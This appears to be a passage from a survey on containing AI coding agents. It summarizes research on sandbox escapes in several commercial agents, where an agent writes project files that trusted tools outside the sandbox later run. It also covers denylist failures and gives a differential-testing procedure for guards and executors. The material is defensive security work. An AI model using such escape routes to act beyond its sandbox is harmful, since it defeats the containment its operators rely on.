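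The most specific objection comes from the security company Pillar. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven ways around the limits of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed within its sandbox but wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or relied on. Development tools automatically act on settings in a project folder, so an agent that can write there may be able to run programs outside the sandbox.

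The sandboxes that Cohen and colleagues studied covered the agent but not the programs that used its files. A sandbox that covered both would contain the damage, so their evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that an agent that can write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place". They recommend running programs that use the agent's files under the agent's restrictions where possible, asking for approval when an agent changes files that trigger automatic actions, and blocking access to powerful local services.

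Two of the four weaknesses are failures of lists. One sandbox allowed everything its rules did not forbid, and one agent trusted a command because of its name. These cases support the criticism of denylists and simple filters at least as much as the criticism of sandboxes.

Pillar sells a product that monitors how other programs use agents' files, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the vendors' responses support the findings themselves. Pillar lists five of the seven problems as fixed. Google considered the two in Antigravity hard to exploit and lowered their severity. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them.

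Rashidi found five papers on isolation and six on access control, but none compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark. The search was not exhaustive, so such a comparison may exist. For now, it is sensible to use both. The sandbox sets limits that hold even if the guard misreads a command, and the guard checks whether the user wants a permitted action. Either can still enforce a badly written policy, and Rashidi notes that the surveyed work on enforcement assumes the policy is correct.

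### Testing a guard against its executor

Differential testing finds mismatches before they reach users. The test program that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built for parsers suggests a procedure for any guard:

1. Start with ordinary calls and generate variations automatically. Record the random seed so that others can reproduce a failure.
2. Send the same bytes to the guard and to the real executor, in the versions that users will run. Replace the tool itself with a harmless recorder.
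3. Convert both results to the same canonical form before comparing them.
4. Separate the cases in which both programs accept the call but read it differently from those in which only one accepts it.
5. Apply the policy to both readings and report every case that violates the safety condition.

Tests need to use the real executor, because a test with a similar library may miss the behaviour that differs. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz started the actual server software and sent calls through its normal entry point. Tests also need two controls: a harmless call that must run, and a forbidden call in its plainest form that the guard must block. The second control rules out a coverage gap.

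Two further checks don't require knowing the right answer. Running the guard's cleaning procedure twice on any test input should give the same result as running it once. The executor's parser should also turn an approved object's canonical text back into the same object.

The second check matters most when the two programs are written in different languages. Kodathala and colleagues tested a Microsoft approval system that computes digests of actions but writes decimal numbers in Python's format instead of the JCS format. For three of five sample numbers, a program in another language would have computed a different digest, and the system would have refused a valid approval. That refusal is safe, but a user would find it hard to understand.

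Developers should repeat these tests whenever the guard, the executor or a library they use changes. The developers of the MCP software kit for Go replaced a parser to fix one mismatch, but the new parser introduced another. Published lists of affected versions cannot replace these tests. Kodathala and colleagues checked three releases of the agent framework Agno for a flaw that let an action change after approval. A public report had listed versions up to 3.0.9 as affected, but the same test found the flaw in 3.0.10 and 3.1.3.
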